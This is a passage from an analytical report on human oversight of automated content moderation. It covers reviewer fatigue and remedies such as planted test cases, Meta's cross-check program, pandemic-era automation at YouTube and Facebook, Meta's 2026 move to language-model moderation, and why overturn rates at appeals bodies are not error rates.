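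Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that users approve about 93% of these prompts. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether users read the prompts. If 7% of the proposed actions were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 93% of prompts. A reviewer who refused 7% at random would have the same approval rate but would stop only 7% of the harmful actions. Telling the two apart requires knowing which actions were harmful.

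In Anthropic's usage data from early 2026, reported by Blockchain News, new users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Habit is only one possible reason for the rise in automatic approval. Anthropic notes in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that manual approval is the default, so some users may be changing a setting that never suited them. People who trusted the agent from the start may also be more likely to reach 750 sessions. The rise in interruptions suggests that many experienced users still supervise the agent by watching it work and stepping in when something looks wrong. Neither figure shows whether experienced users stop a larger share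 of harmful actions than new users do.

Reviewers who only approve may also lose the skills they need when the system fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies to AI agents an old observation about automation, that operators get less practice as a system does more by itself, and so are less ready when it fails. The paper also warns of a feedback loop in which developers train the next system on approvals that people gave without much thought. A deferral system that sends people only hard cases avoids the boredom of constant approval, but it also removes the easy cases that new reviewers could learn from.

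### Queues of hard and disturbing cases

An evaluator that filters well can make the remaining cases more of a strain on human reviewers. Suppose 2% of 10,000 reported posts on a platform are graphic, and the evaluator sends all of those to a person but decides 95% of the others. The queue then holds 200 graphic posts and 490 others, so the graphic share rises from 2% to 29%. A moderator who reviews 500 posts a day would see about 145 graphic ones, compared with about ten in an unfiltered queue.

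Experiments with letters and coloured dots can't measure how reviewing graphic posts affects a person, and court records are a poor substitute. If the strain drives moderators to quit, accuracy will also suffer. Raters in the DeepMind fact-checking study became more accurate with practice, and a platform loses that kind of gain whenever an experienced reviewer leaves. A company that counts only how many cases it saves its staff would miss both the strain and the lost accuracy. It could limit them by capping the number of graphic posts per shift and mixing in other work, although the cap would lower its review capacity.

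### Remedies and where researchers tested them

Most of the evidence on remedies comes from studies of people who were not reviewing AI verdicts. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 2026) survey earlier attempts to stop people missing rare targets and test one of their own. The table lists their visual-search evidence alongside results from the bail hearings and DeepMind's fact-checking study.

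| Remedy | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A long meal break | Judges in bail hearings | No change in release rates after the meal |
| A forced delay before answering | People in visual searches | The low-prevalence effect remained |
| Video recording of the searcher | People in visual searches | Better detection overall, but the low-prevalence effect was no smaller |
| A second reader | People in visual searches | A smaller low-prevalence effect in one study, no reduction in another |
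| Known targets planted among the real cases | Students in visual searches | More rare targets found, with few false alarms |
| Hiding the AI's reasoning and verdict | Raters of sentences an AI was unsure about | More often right where the AI was wrong, less often where it was right |

Only the last row comes from people reviewing an AI's output, and it concerns over-reliance rather than fatigue. A less drastic version is to have reviewers record their own verdict before they see the evaluator's. Mitchell and colleagues support this indirectly, citing research in which people agreed more readily with an AI's decision when they saw it before forming their own. They also recommend rotating reviewers to protect their attention, but did not test this. The bail hearings are weak evidence against breaks in general, since those judges had only one scheduled break per shift and took few informal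 ones. Short, frequent breaks might work better.

Planted cases have the most promising results. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students searched for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained a T. They did this once with nothing added and once with 50 extra displays that came with feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays were scattered through the task and all contained a T. The other students saw the extra displays in a single block, and half of those displays contained a T. Both methods significantly improved detection in the original 250 displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. Students also spent about 8% longer on displays without a T.

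In later experiments in the same paper, students searched for two different targets, and the benefit for each depended on how often it appeared among the planted cases. The planted cases appear to work mainly by making that kind of target seem more common, and feedback alone did not explain the gain. Planting known errors in a company's review queue should therefore help reviewers find similar errors, but not errors of a kind that nobody has yet discovered. Airport security already uses a similar method, in which software projects fictitious weapons into X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners when they have found one.

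Planting errors adds a manageable amount of work. If 1% of 1,000 real cases contain an error, adding 100 planted errors raises the share that reviewers see to 10%. Planted errors also provide a direct estimate of how many errors each reviewer misses, which approval and overturn rates cannot provide. Planting clear violations might also slow category stretching by keeping real examples in view, but none of these experiments tested that. To detect stretching, a company could slip the same borderline cases into the queue every few months and check whether the verdicts change. When the material is graphic, though, every planted case adds to the strain on the reviewer.

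False alarms are another possible drawback. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier series of seven remedies, of which only bursts of frequent targets with feedback raised detection. These bursts also raised false alarms. For a moderation team, this could mean overturning more sound verdicts.

Adding a second reader is the most expensive remedy because it doubles the work. It also helps less if both reviewers have come to expect no errors in the same queue and so miss the same ones, which may be why the results for second readers are mixed. A company could reduce this shared expectation by also giving the second reader cases from another queue with more errors.

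## The record of escalation on large platforms

The records of large platforms cover millions of real posts, including periods when reviewers could not keep up, but they can't isolate one cause of reviewers' mistakes at a time, as laboratory studies can. The best-documented episodes are Meta's programme of extra review for prominent accounts, YouTube and Facebook sending reviewers home in the spring of 2020, and Meta's replacement of much human review with language models in 2026. Most of the numbers come from the companies.

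### From a classifier's score to a specialist team

A post on Facebook or Instagram enters moderation when a user reports it or a classifier flags it. A classifier is a model that scores how likely a post is to break a particular rule. Software acts automatically on the highest-scoring posts, and less certain cases go into a ranked queue for human reviewers.

The Oversight Board's 2022 *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program* is the most detailed public description of the later steps. Once a model or a reviewer had found a violation, software checked whether the account had a "technical correction", which exempted it from enforcement of a particular rule. Meta applied about a thousand of these a day. If the account had none, the post might still qualify for extra human review before any penalty. For most accounts, a program called the cross-check ranker decided this based on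 how sensitive the topic and the account were, how severe the penalty would be, how many people the post would reach, and how likely the finding was to be a mistake.

Extra review began with a regional market team, whose members knew the local language and context. The Early Response Team was above it and could apply rules that ordinary reviewers could not, such as an allowance for newsworthy posts that would otherwise have to come down. A first reviewer could therefore follow the ordinary rulebook correctly and still remove a post that Meta's full policy would have kept. But the Early Response Team lacked regional and language expertise, so it relied on the market team's translations and notes.

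Companies publish more about how many decisions they make than about how they make them. Facebook's *Community Standards Enforcement Report August 2020* (2020) is one example of the figures they publish routinely. The Board obtained other figures by asking for them.

| Step | What decides it | What Meta has disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | A classifier's score or a user's report | Share of violating posts that Meta found before users reported them |
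| Automatic action | Whether the score is high enough | Number of posts acted on under each rule, but not the score required |
| Place in the queue | Severity, spread and likelihood of a violation | The factors, but not their weights |
| First reviewer | The ordinary rulebook | Appeals and restored posts, with reviewers' and software's decisions combined |
| Specialist team | Context, exceptions and the full policy | Share of cases that reach it through cross-check, and average delays |

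In 2022, only about 0.01% of the content that Meta had identified for enforcement reached the last step, in which cross-check sent it to reviewers with these wider powers. Meta was making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so if both figures cover the same content, that is about 10,000 posts a day. The Board pointed out that even 99% accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day.

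### Cross-check and the cost of waiting

Meta designed its cross-check program to prevent wrongful removals. The program guaranteed human review of posts from listed accounts before Meta took any action against those posts. From 2021, other users' posts could also get extra review, but only if a ranking system gave them high priority and reviewers had time left.

Meta's review lists included governments, media organisations, advertisers, celebrities and accounts that Meta had often penalised by mistake. Among other things, Meta considered how senior an executive would have to get involved if it made an error. A dedicated team enrolled eligible government officials, but Meta had no comparable system for finding journalists or human rights defenders. The United States and Canada had 9% of Facebook's monthly users, but 20% of the listed accounts and 42% of the posts reviewed through the lists.

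A listed account's post could go through five reviews, counting the original finding, and it stayed up if any later reviewer cleared it. Removal therefore required every reviewer to agree, rather than a majority. Suppose each extra reviewer wrongly clears 10% of violating posts and wrongly condemns 20% of harmless ones, and the reviewers err independently. After two extra reviews, 19% of the violating posts stay up and 4% of the harmless ones come down. After four, 34% of the violating posts stay up and 0.16% of the harmless ones come down. More reviews reduce wrongful removals but leave more violations up. Meta told the Board that it preferred to err by leaving violations up for cross-checked posts because of "the perception of censorship".

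The posts also remained fully visible during the reviews. Meta's goal was for the market team to review posts within 12 to 120 hours, depending on severity, but the mean time to a final decision was more than five days. The mean was about 12 days for posts from the United States and 17 for posts from Afghanistan and Syria, and one decision took 222 days. The overall mean was probably well above five days, because posts from the United States and Canada alone would contribute five days to it if the American average also held for Canada and the figures cover the same period. Meta acknowledged that posts get most of their views soon after they are published, so even a correct removal after five days prevents little of the harm.

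The Board's opinion cites press reports that the Brazilian footballer Neymar posted intimate images of another person without consent. According to those reports, the video stayed up for more than a day and received 56 million views. Meta attributed the delay to a backlog. It removed the content but did not disable the account, although it told the Board that disabling the account was the normal penalty.

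A deferral rule is incomplete unless it covers what happens to a case while it awaits review. The Board recommended that Meta remove or hide posts with suspected severe violations during further review. That would not suit every case, because a wrongful removal during a fast-moving news event also does most of its damage early. But Meta's rule for listed accounts left posts up however severe the suspected harm, so reviewers had the least time to act in the cases where delay was most dangerous.

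The guaranteed reviews also used up capacity that other users needed. Market teams had to deal with listed accounts before the posts the ranker had chosen. A ranked post that nobody reached within two to four days dropped out of the queue, and Meta then enforced the original finding without further review. Reviewers cleared about 70% to 80% of the ranked posts they reached. Many of the posts that dropped out were therefore probably harmless too, though perhaps a smaller share, since the ranker had given them lower priority.

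For listed accounts, the share of findings that reviewers reversed ranged from 30% to 90% over the year. When the share was low, Meta was giving its scarcest reviewers posts that mostly broke the rules, while other posts, most of which did not, went unreviewed. This is the misallocation described in the theory of limited capacity.

Meta called this overturn rate the "efficacy rate" of cross-check and wanted it to be high. But a reversal only means that a later reviewer disagreed with the original finding. A team that cleared everything an important advertiser posted would have an overturn rate of 100%. In May 2021 the Board had asked Meta to report how error rates under cross-check compared with those in ordinary enforcement. In 2022 Meta still provided no evidence that it measured whether cross-check decisions were more accurate. The opinion is therefore strong evidence of unequal access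 and harmful delay, but it can't show whether the extra reviews improved the final decisions.

### When the reviewers went home

YouTube normally sends videos that its systems flag to human reviewers. In March 2020 it abruptly lost much of its reviewing capacity because of the pandemic. According to its *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube chose to let software remove more videos without review and accept more mistakes, rather than limit removals to what the remaining reviewers could handle and leave more harmful videos up.

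YouTube removed about 11 million videos from April to June, more than twice as many as in the previous quarter. The company deliberately accepted lower accuracy from its systems in detecting violent extremism and danger to children, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*, and YouTube reinstated 161,000 videos, about four times as many as before.

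Owners appealed about 3% of video removals in each quarter, but the share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Reinstated videos therefore rose from roughly 0.8% of all removals to about 1.5%. If nearly all reinstatements corrected real mistakes, these percentages are minimum rates of mistaken removal.

The true number of mistakes may have been far higher. YouTube says its reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter. In spring 2020, software may have removed many videos that reviewers would have cleared, although the company does not say how many. The videos' owners also had less reason than usual to complain. When YouTube removed a video without human review, it issued a strike, which counts towards penalties on an account, only if it was very confident of a violation. And 42% of the removed videos had no views, while another 24% had at most ten, as Axios' *YouTube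 removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020) reports.

Some of Facebook's counts rose and others fell. The table takes the counts for hate speech on Instagram from the company's own announcement and the rest from Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide* (2020).

| Posts acted on | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, Facebook | 9.6 million | 22.5 million |
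| Hate speech, Instagram | 0.8 million | 3.3 million |
| Terrorism, Facebook | 6.3 million | 8.7 million |
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 25.4 million | 15.1 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Facebook | 1.7 million | 0.9 million |
| Suicide and self-injury, Instagram | 1.3 million | 0.3 million |
| Child nudity and sexual exploitation, Instagram | about 1 million | 0.5 million |

Guy Rosen, then Facebook's vice president of integrity, explained in that announcement, *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020), that the company relied heavily on people to review posts about suicide and child exploitation, so having fewer reviewers meant fewer removals. Hate speech removals rose because the company had improved its automated detection and extended it to more languages.

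That is plausible, but comparing two quarters can't separate the effect of losing reviewers from everything else that changed. Facebook's actions on suicide and self-injury had already fallen from 5 million to 1.7 million in the quarter before, when reviewers were working for most of it. The pandemic may also have changed what people posted. No similar group of posts kept its reviewers, so nobody can say how many removals there would have been if reviewers had stayed.

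The hate speech figures also don't show whether the extra removals were correct. Facebook said it found 95% of the hate speech it acted on before any user reported it, up from 89%. Those percentages imply that users were first to report roughly 1.1 million of the posts it acted on in each quarter, so almost all of the increase came from Facebook's own detection. But the 95% is a share of the posts Facebook acted on. It includes wrongful removals and leaves out hate speech that nobody found, so it can rise when a classifier becomes more aggressive without becoming more accurate.

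Facebook also often could not offer appeals, the usual check on such removals, and their number fell to nearly zero. It lacked the capacity to estimate how often users saw nudity or graphic violence, so those figures are missing too. Facebook still restored 533,000 posts without an appeal after removing them as terrorist content. That equals about 6% of its terrorism removals that quarter, though some of the posts may have been removed in earlier quarters. Counting only successful appeals would have revealed almost no mistakes.

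A restored post doesn't always mean the removal was a mistake. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* page says the company clarified its nudity policy in late 2020 and restored some earlier posts under the new version, which changed a restoration figure it had already published. Some of those removals may have been correct under the rules at the time. A change in the rules can therefore raise the number of restored posts even if reviewers and classifiers perform as before.

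### Meta's language models and its staff's objections

Meta (2026) announced in March that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI for enforcement and rely less on outside companies that supply moderators. It promised to deploy only systems that had consistently outperformed existing methods. In early tests, one system found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also said the new systems covered languages spoken by 98% of people online, while its earlier technology had covered about 80 languages.

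The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises a Financial Times report, says that Meta had already replaced about half of human moderation requests with language models and planned to raise that share above 90% for some kinds of content by the end of the year. In May, Meta had also announced 8,000 job cuts, including staff from the teams that deal with abuse, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* (2026).

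These requests are broadly the cases Meta used to pass to people. A language model now comes between the older classifiers and the human reviewers, much as GPT-6 came after JEV in the cascade tests.

On 25 November 2026 the Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who thought the new arrangement was not working. According to *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026), they described "skeleton teams", some with two-thirds or half of their former staff. One employee had tried to report a problem to certain teams and found that they no longer existed. The employees said the AI often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts it should have kept. They also said users now found it harder to reach anyone who could correct a mistake.

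Meta replied that in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more actual violations. It had cited the same figures in response to the Financial Times report, so either the results had barely changed since the summer or Meta was repeating old ones.

Taken at face value, the figures describe a modest improvement. Suppose reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 correctly and 100 by mistake. An AI with 10% more correct removals and 13% fewer mistakes would remove 990 correctly and 87 by mistake, so the share of wrongful removals would fall from 10% to about 8%. A platform that wrongly removed a million posts under the old system would still wrongly remove 870,000.

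The staff's complaint about languages could be true at the same time. Suppose 90% of the reviewers' mistakes are in widely used languages and 10% in others. If the AI makes 20% fewer mistakes in the first group and 50% more in the second, the total is

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.87

of what it was, which is exactly 13% fewer. Meta's statement gives no breakdown by language, so it can't rule this out.

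Meta's models may be more accurate than people on average, as the company says, but it could still lose accuracy by keeping the hardest cases from human reviewers, as the results of DeepMind's fact-checking study suggest. Meta also says it tests its systems against the decisions of its most experienced reviewers. If those decisions define what counts as a mistake, the test measures agreement with specialists, who can be wrong about a contested post.

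The employees' accounts are good evidence for what they saw directly, such as disbanded teams and unanswered questions, but weaker evidence that the AI makes more mistakes than people did. Staff who handle complaints mostly see the cases that went wrong, and those who spoke to a newspaper may be unusually critical or worried about their jobs. None of the accounts Dupré relates includes an error rate.

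Losing access to a human reviewer may be the more serious problem. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that users could often appeal only through more AI. In March, Meta had planned to leave the final decision on appeals of disabled accounts to people. Both accounts could be accurate if AI handles the early stages and few users get past them, in which case the final human review would help few of those who appeal.

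Automated appeals can also make a platform's record look better than it is. If the system that decides appeals tends to make the same mistakes as the system that removed the posts, it will uphold many wrongful removals. The platform will then report fewer successful appeals and admit fewer errors, even if it makes just as many. Anyone comparing Meta's restoration figures from before and after 2026 would need to know who or what decided the appeals.

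Outsiders can check little of this so far. The Oversight Board's co-chairs welcomed possible benefits of the new systems, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. But in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues also called for independent oversight and asked Meta to publish its test results, including how the systems perform across cultures and conflict zones. By October the Board had confidential access to the early deployment and was preparing guidance for the whole industry.

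European regulation has produced more detailed counts, but only for EU member states. The Board had asked Meta to publish the number of account restrictions by region and country, with reasons. In its update for the second half of 2025, Meta marked the recommendation as complete, pointing to its reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which give this information for member states. Such counts can show a sudden rise in restrictions in one country, but someone has to re-examine a sample of the restrictions to find out how many were wrong.

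### A comparison that could settle the dispute

Meta could test the staff's claims by randomly assigning some posts to the language model and others to ordinary reviewers, which would provide the comparison group that was missing in 2020. Specialists would then judge all the posts again without knowing whether the model or a person had made the original decision. The test should include a separate sample of posts that the older classifiers would have sent to people, because a loss of accuracy on those posts might not show in the overall average.

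If ordinary reviewers are wrong on 10% of posts, confirming a 13% reduction in mistakes would take about 7,900 posts in each group by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference). Detecting a 50% increase in mistakes in one language would take about 700 in each, so a platform could find out with relatively few reviews whether its new system was doing serious harm in that language. Confirming the 13% reduction would need about 16,000 specialist reviews in total, less than two days' work at the rough rate of 10,000 posts a day that cross-check's specialists may have handled in 2022.

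## The record of appeals bodies

Some users can take a platform's decision to a body outside the company. Of the two best-documented bodies, the Oversight Board rules in depth on a handful of Meta's decisions each year, and Meta has to obey. Appeals Centre Europe takes every eligible dispute that EU users bring about several large platforms, but the platforms can ignore its rulings.

### Complaints inside and outside the platform

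People usually complain to the platform first. In the EU, Article 20 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to run an internal complaint system and forbids them to decide complaints by automated means alone. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, but the rule doesn't ensure that they review complaints carefully. This is a category rule, like Meta's plan to leave appeals of disabled accounts to people, but it has the force of law and covers all kinds of complaint.

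Under commitments that became binding on 30 November 2026, Meta has four months to add a text box in which EU users can explain an appeal about a removed or demoted post, and to let them attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). This will make it easier for users to give Meta information its systems lacked. Wrongful account suspensions remain an unsolved problem, as Ströbele Romero notes in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* (2026).

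Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can appeal to the Oversight Board, and Meta can also refer cases to it. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual cases unless doing so could break the law.

Article 21 of the DSA created the other design, the certified out-of-court dispute body. These bodies cannot impose their decisions, but platforms must engage with them in good faith. The Irish media regulator certified Appeals Centre Europe, which is free for users. The Irish broadcaster RTÉ reports that the centre started with a one-time grant from the Oversight Board's trust and now charges platforms a fee for each case.

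The Centre first checks that a dispute falls within its scope, then asks the platform for the content. If the disputed post is still online, staff can follow the user's link instead. Once staff have the content, they decide whether the platform followed its own rules, taking human rights into account. If they don't receive it within 30 days, the Centre may issue a default decision in the user's favour, without judging the content.

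| | Oversight Board, 2024 | Appeals Centre Europe, April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cases received | 558,235 | over 24,000 |
| Cases it takes | A few that it selects | All eligible disputes |
| Decisions | 65 | over 10,200, including 2,907 after seeing the content |
| Binding on the platform | Yes | No |
| Average time | Not in its annual report | 65 days |

### How the Board chooses, and what choosing does

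According to its *2024 Annual Report*, the Oversight Board received a third more cases in 2024 than in 2023 and issued about one decision for every 8,600 received. It looks for cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, so it will almost never rule on an ordinary mistake about an ordinary post.

The annual report gives no overturn rate, but a minimum can be calculated. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were summary decisions. The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* explains that the Board issues these when Meta changes its mind about a post after the Board has selected it. Meta therefore abandoned its original position in at least 48% of the decisions.

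Those reversals suggest that Meta's staff can correct some mistakes just by looking again, before any panel deliberates. Meta's own appeals process had presumably missed these mistakes, since users normally have to go through it before appealing to the Board. But the Board selected these posts from hundreds of thousands, perhaps partly because they looked like mistakes, so Meta would not necessarily reverse half of the rest.

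The annual report doesn't say how long the Board takes either, but one recent case gives some idea. Meta disabled an Instagram account in February 2026, and the Board announced on 2 December that it would examine the decision (Oversight Board, *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case*, 2026). At least nine months passed before the Board asked for public comments, though some of that time may have been before Meta referred the case.

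### The first ruling on a banned account

The Oversight Board's charter doesn't allow it to hear appeals from users who have lost their accounts, although such users have complained to its members since 2020. Its first ruling on a permanent ban, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), was a pilot that began with a referral from Meta.

In 2025 Meta disabled an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers. Two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face. Meta reviewed them only after she complained to employees she knew, and the first escalation led to the removal of a different post, which had insulted her. Meta identified the threats and disabled the account only after a second escalation.

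In June 2026 the Board upheld the ban but criticised much of what had led to it. It said Meta should have reviewed the threats promptly, and that a target without contacts at the company would have had no recourse. For bans on safety grounds, Meta's reviewers weigh factors as broad as "user behavior and recent activity", so two reviewers could reach different outcomes from the same facts. Meta also had few penalties to choose from. It does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules, and short of a ban it only stops them from broadcasting live. It had restricted this account ten times, but the violations continued.

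Because this was a pilot, the Board made no formal recommendations, which Meta would have had to answer publicly within 60 days. Instead, it set out principles for the whole industry. One is that companies should let users give written reasons for an appeal and should prioritise human review in "edge cases". Article 20 is stricter because it requires human supervision of every complaint decision. The Board's principle would let a company spend more of its reviewers' time on contested cases, but it relies on software to identify them.

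The ruling is weak evidence of how often Meta bans people wrongly, because Meta chose the case. The more than 750 public comments the Board received are no better as a measure, because people with a grievance are much more likely to comment. Most of the comments came from users who did not understand why they had lost their accounts or thought the reason was wrong, and many said that no person seemed to have looked at their case, even on appeal. Still, commenters repeatedly complained that Meta had banned people for posting child sexual exploitation material when they had posted nothing like it, and that complaint is worth auditing.

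### Rulings without the file

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report April 2025 to March 2026* lists 24,000 disputes received, of which about 12,400 were eligible. After examining the content, the Centre upheld the platform's decision in 1,193 cases and overturned it in 1,714. The other 7,378 decisions, 72% of the total, were default decisions because the platform had sent no content.

The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 59% of the cases it decided after seeing the content. Counting default decisions as overturns would raise the rate to 88%, but a default decision includes no finding that the platform was wrong. If the Centre had been able to examine every case, its overturn rate could have been anywhere from 17% to 88%.

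The missing cases were not spread evenly.

| What the user disputed | Eligible disputes | Decided after seeing the content | Platform overturned, among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| A suspended account | over 5,000 | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| A removed post | around 2,000 | nearly 600 | 52% |
| A post left up | nearly 5,000 | over 2,100 | 63% |

Appeals Centre Europe did best with posts that were still online, because it could view them without the platform's help. A removed post or suspended account is usually no longer public, and the platform holds the only reliable copy. In the year to September 2026, the Centre asked Google for more than 850 items and received two, according to the Centre's *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026).

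When an account is suspended, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes answered that they could not find it, or sent only the user's profile description. Sometimes they argued, wrongly in the Centre's view, that suspensions for repeated violations fall outside Article 21. A single post would often not be enough to decide whether a ban was right, because Meta disables many accounts for accumulating too many strikes, and a panel would need the whole history to review those cases.

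The 35% overturn rate for accounts is especially hard to interpret because the sample is small and the report doesn't establish how platforms choose which cases to send. The rate understates how often platforms are wrong if they more readily send cases they expect to win, but it may be about right for the disputes the Centre receives if they mostly send whatever they can find.

The Oversight Board had far more information about the banned Instagram account than outsiders did. Meta answered all of the Board's questions about the account, and the journalist sent a statement describing threats and stalking elsewhere. SMEX, a digital rights group that commented on the case, said the Board's call for comments gave too little detail to judge whether the ban followed Meta's published rules.

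Without the platform's file, a panel can check that a dispute is eligible, record that the platform did not cooperate and rule for the user by default. The user then gets a favourable decision, but it contains no reasons that could persuade the platform or teach it anything about its evaluator. Letting users bring the evidence themselves would partly fix this. Under the Board's principles, people could download a record of their violations and still see the reasons for a ban after losing access. A user could give that record to the Appeals Centre, which would still need a way to confirm that it was complete.

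### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Suppose a platform makes a million decisions, of which 980,000 are right and 20,000 (2%) are wrong. If users appeal 5% of the wrong decisions and 0.05% of the right ones, the appeals body will hear 1,000 appeals against wrong decisions and 490 against right ones. If it always rules correctly, it will overturn 1,000 of those 1,490 decisions, or 67%, although the platform was right 98% of the time.

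In general, let e be the share of decisions that are wrong, a the share of wronged users who appeal and b the share of other users who appeal. Then

overturn rate = (e × a) / (e × a + (1 − e) × b).

The same overturn rate can come from very different error rates, and the same error rate can produce very different overturn rates.

| Decisions that are wrong | Wronged users who appeal | Other users who appeal | Appeals that succeed |
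|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5% | 0.05% | 67% |
| 10% | 5% | 0.27% | 67% |
| 2% | 5% | 0.5% | 17% |

A platform could move from the first row to the third without making more mistakes, for example by adding a one-click appeal button that people press whether or not they have a case. Calculating the error rate from the overturn rate requires knowing how much more likely wronged users are to appeal than other users, and finding that out requires an audit of decisions nobody appealed.

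How often the Appeals Centre overturns platforms' decisions depends on who complains and which rule is in question. Three civil society organisations that work on hate speech submitted more than 1,000 of the disputes it examined, roughly a third of the total if they all fell in the same year. The Centre overturned the platform's decision in 68% of those disputes. Without them, its overall rate would have been about 54% instead of 59%. Among posts that platforms had left up, the Centre overturned 80% of decisions about suspected scams, in a sample of only 45, and 31% of decisions about misinformation.

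The Centre's rate has since risen to 74% for October 2025 to September 2026, a period that overlaps with the earlier one by six months. Scam cases account for only a little of the increase. The Centre found violations in 86% of more than 1,000 scam cases and decided nearly 5,000 cases in total after reviewing the content, according to EconoTimes' *EU Appeals Center Finds Rule Breaches in 86% of 1,000+ Scam Cases* (2026). Those figures imply a rate of about 71% for the other cases. Platforms may have become less accurate, or organisations may have become better at picking disputes they can win. Users can also now let the platform reverse its decision when the Centre first contacts it, which could raise or lower the rate depending on how the Centre counts those reversals.

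Low success rates need to be read with the same care. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reports in *Appeals by Reporters* that it approved one appeal from people who had reported content, rejected eight and classed 144 as invalid, mostly because they were not really appeals. The success rate is 1% of everything received or 11% of the valid appeals, but nine valid appeals are too few for either figure to mean much.

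As with cross-check, an overturned decision may reflect only a disagreement. This matters little when the mistake is clear, such as removing a nude photograph that met Meta's requirements for blurring, but in a contested case a second appeals body might have sided with the platform. The Centre earns a fee for each case and depends on users to bring them, so it has some incentive to be generous to users, though its figures don't prove that it is. Another certified body could test this by judging a random sample of the same cases without seeing the Centre's rulings.

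### Who never appeals

In the invented example, 19,000 of the 20,000 wronged users never appeal. The 1,000 successful appeals amount to 0.1% of all decisions, while the true error rate is 2%. Agarwal and colleagues count only the platform's own reversals in their minimum number of errors. An outside body's rulings provide such a minimum only if it reads the rules correctly.

Appeals are unevenly distributed across regions. A third of the cases submitted to the Oversight Board in 2024 came from the United States and Canada, which had 9% of Facebook's monthly users when the Board examined cross-check in 2022. Only 7% came from Central and South Asia, which includes India, and 3% from Sub-Saharan Africa. Fewer people in those regions may know about the Board or expect anything from it, which seems a more likely explanation than Meta making better decisions there.

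A similar pattern appears inside the EU. The Appeals Centre received more eligible disputes from Belgium than from Germany, which has about seven times as many people. One of the three hate speech organisations is based in Belgium, and another is in Slovakia, which came fifth in disputes per head. Platforms have done little to tell users they can appeal to an outside body, and the Centre calls its service "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to RTÉ.

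Other people know about the appeals bodies but can't use them. Many people who commented on the Board's account case said Meta had banned them over child exploitation material they never posted, or after strangers had taken over their accounts. The Board cannot hear such appeals, and the Appeals Centre excludes disputes about hacked accounts and child sexual abuse material. Unless another certified body accepts the case, an EU user with one of these complaints has only Meta's internal process. A company that looked for its errors in these two bodies' records would find almost nothing about two of the problems banned users most wanted to report.

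Some people don't contest decisions against them. In February 2026, Meta disabled an account that had used a picture of Romanian fascist leaders and a racial slur in its name. The account's holder never appealed, according to the Oversight Board. Perhaps they expected to lose, or opened another account. The Board will examine the ban only because Meta referred it.

Organisations can fill some of the gap by appealing about posts that individuals would tolerate or never see. The Slovak group digiQ submitted hate speech in Slovak that platforms' filters had missed or that nobody had assessed, and the Appeals Centre overturned the platform in 84% of the digiQ cases it examined. This fits Meta staff's complaints about smaller languages. But digiQ submits posts it already believes break the rules, so the 84% doesn't measure the share of Slovak hate speech that platforms miss. The result is a good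 reason to audit a random sample of Slovak posts, which would measure that share.

### What a late correction is worth

According to Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025), the Centre took 65 days on average, well within the 90 days that the law allows in normal cases. That is quick for a body that may have to wait a month for the content, but far longer than even the delays under cross-check. If the views a post has yet to receive halve every week, only about 0.2% of them remain after 65 days, so removing or restoring the post then would make little difference.

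The platform also has to act on the ruling. The Appeals Centre sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions on cases from the three hate speech organisations and knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. An AI-manipulated news video about the war in Ukraine was still online in mid-April 2026, after the Centre had ruled that it broke TikTok's rules. A binding ruling from the Oversight Board avoids this problem, but very few users will get one.

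Some corrections are still useful months later. A Czech photographer disputed the removal of an artistic nude in December 2025, and Meta restored it in March. That was too late for the picture's first audience, but the photographer got back part of a portfolio. A strike on a Meta account expires after a year, so removing a wrongful one after 65 days spares the user about ten months of increased risk. A ruling may also affect how the platform treats similar posts later.

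Delay does the least harm when the dispute is over an account. If the platform restores an account after 65 days, someone who would have used it steadily for the next two years still gets about 91% of that use and recovers their old photographs and contacts. A slow outside panel could therefore do the most good in account cases, but platforms gave the Centre what it needed in fewer than 3% of them.

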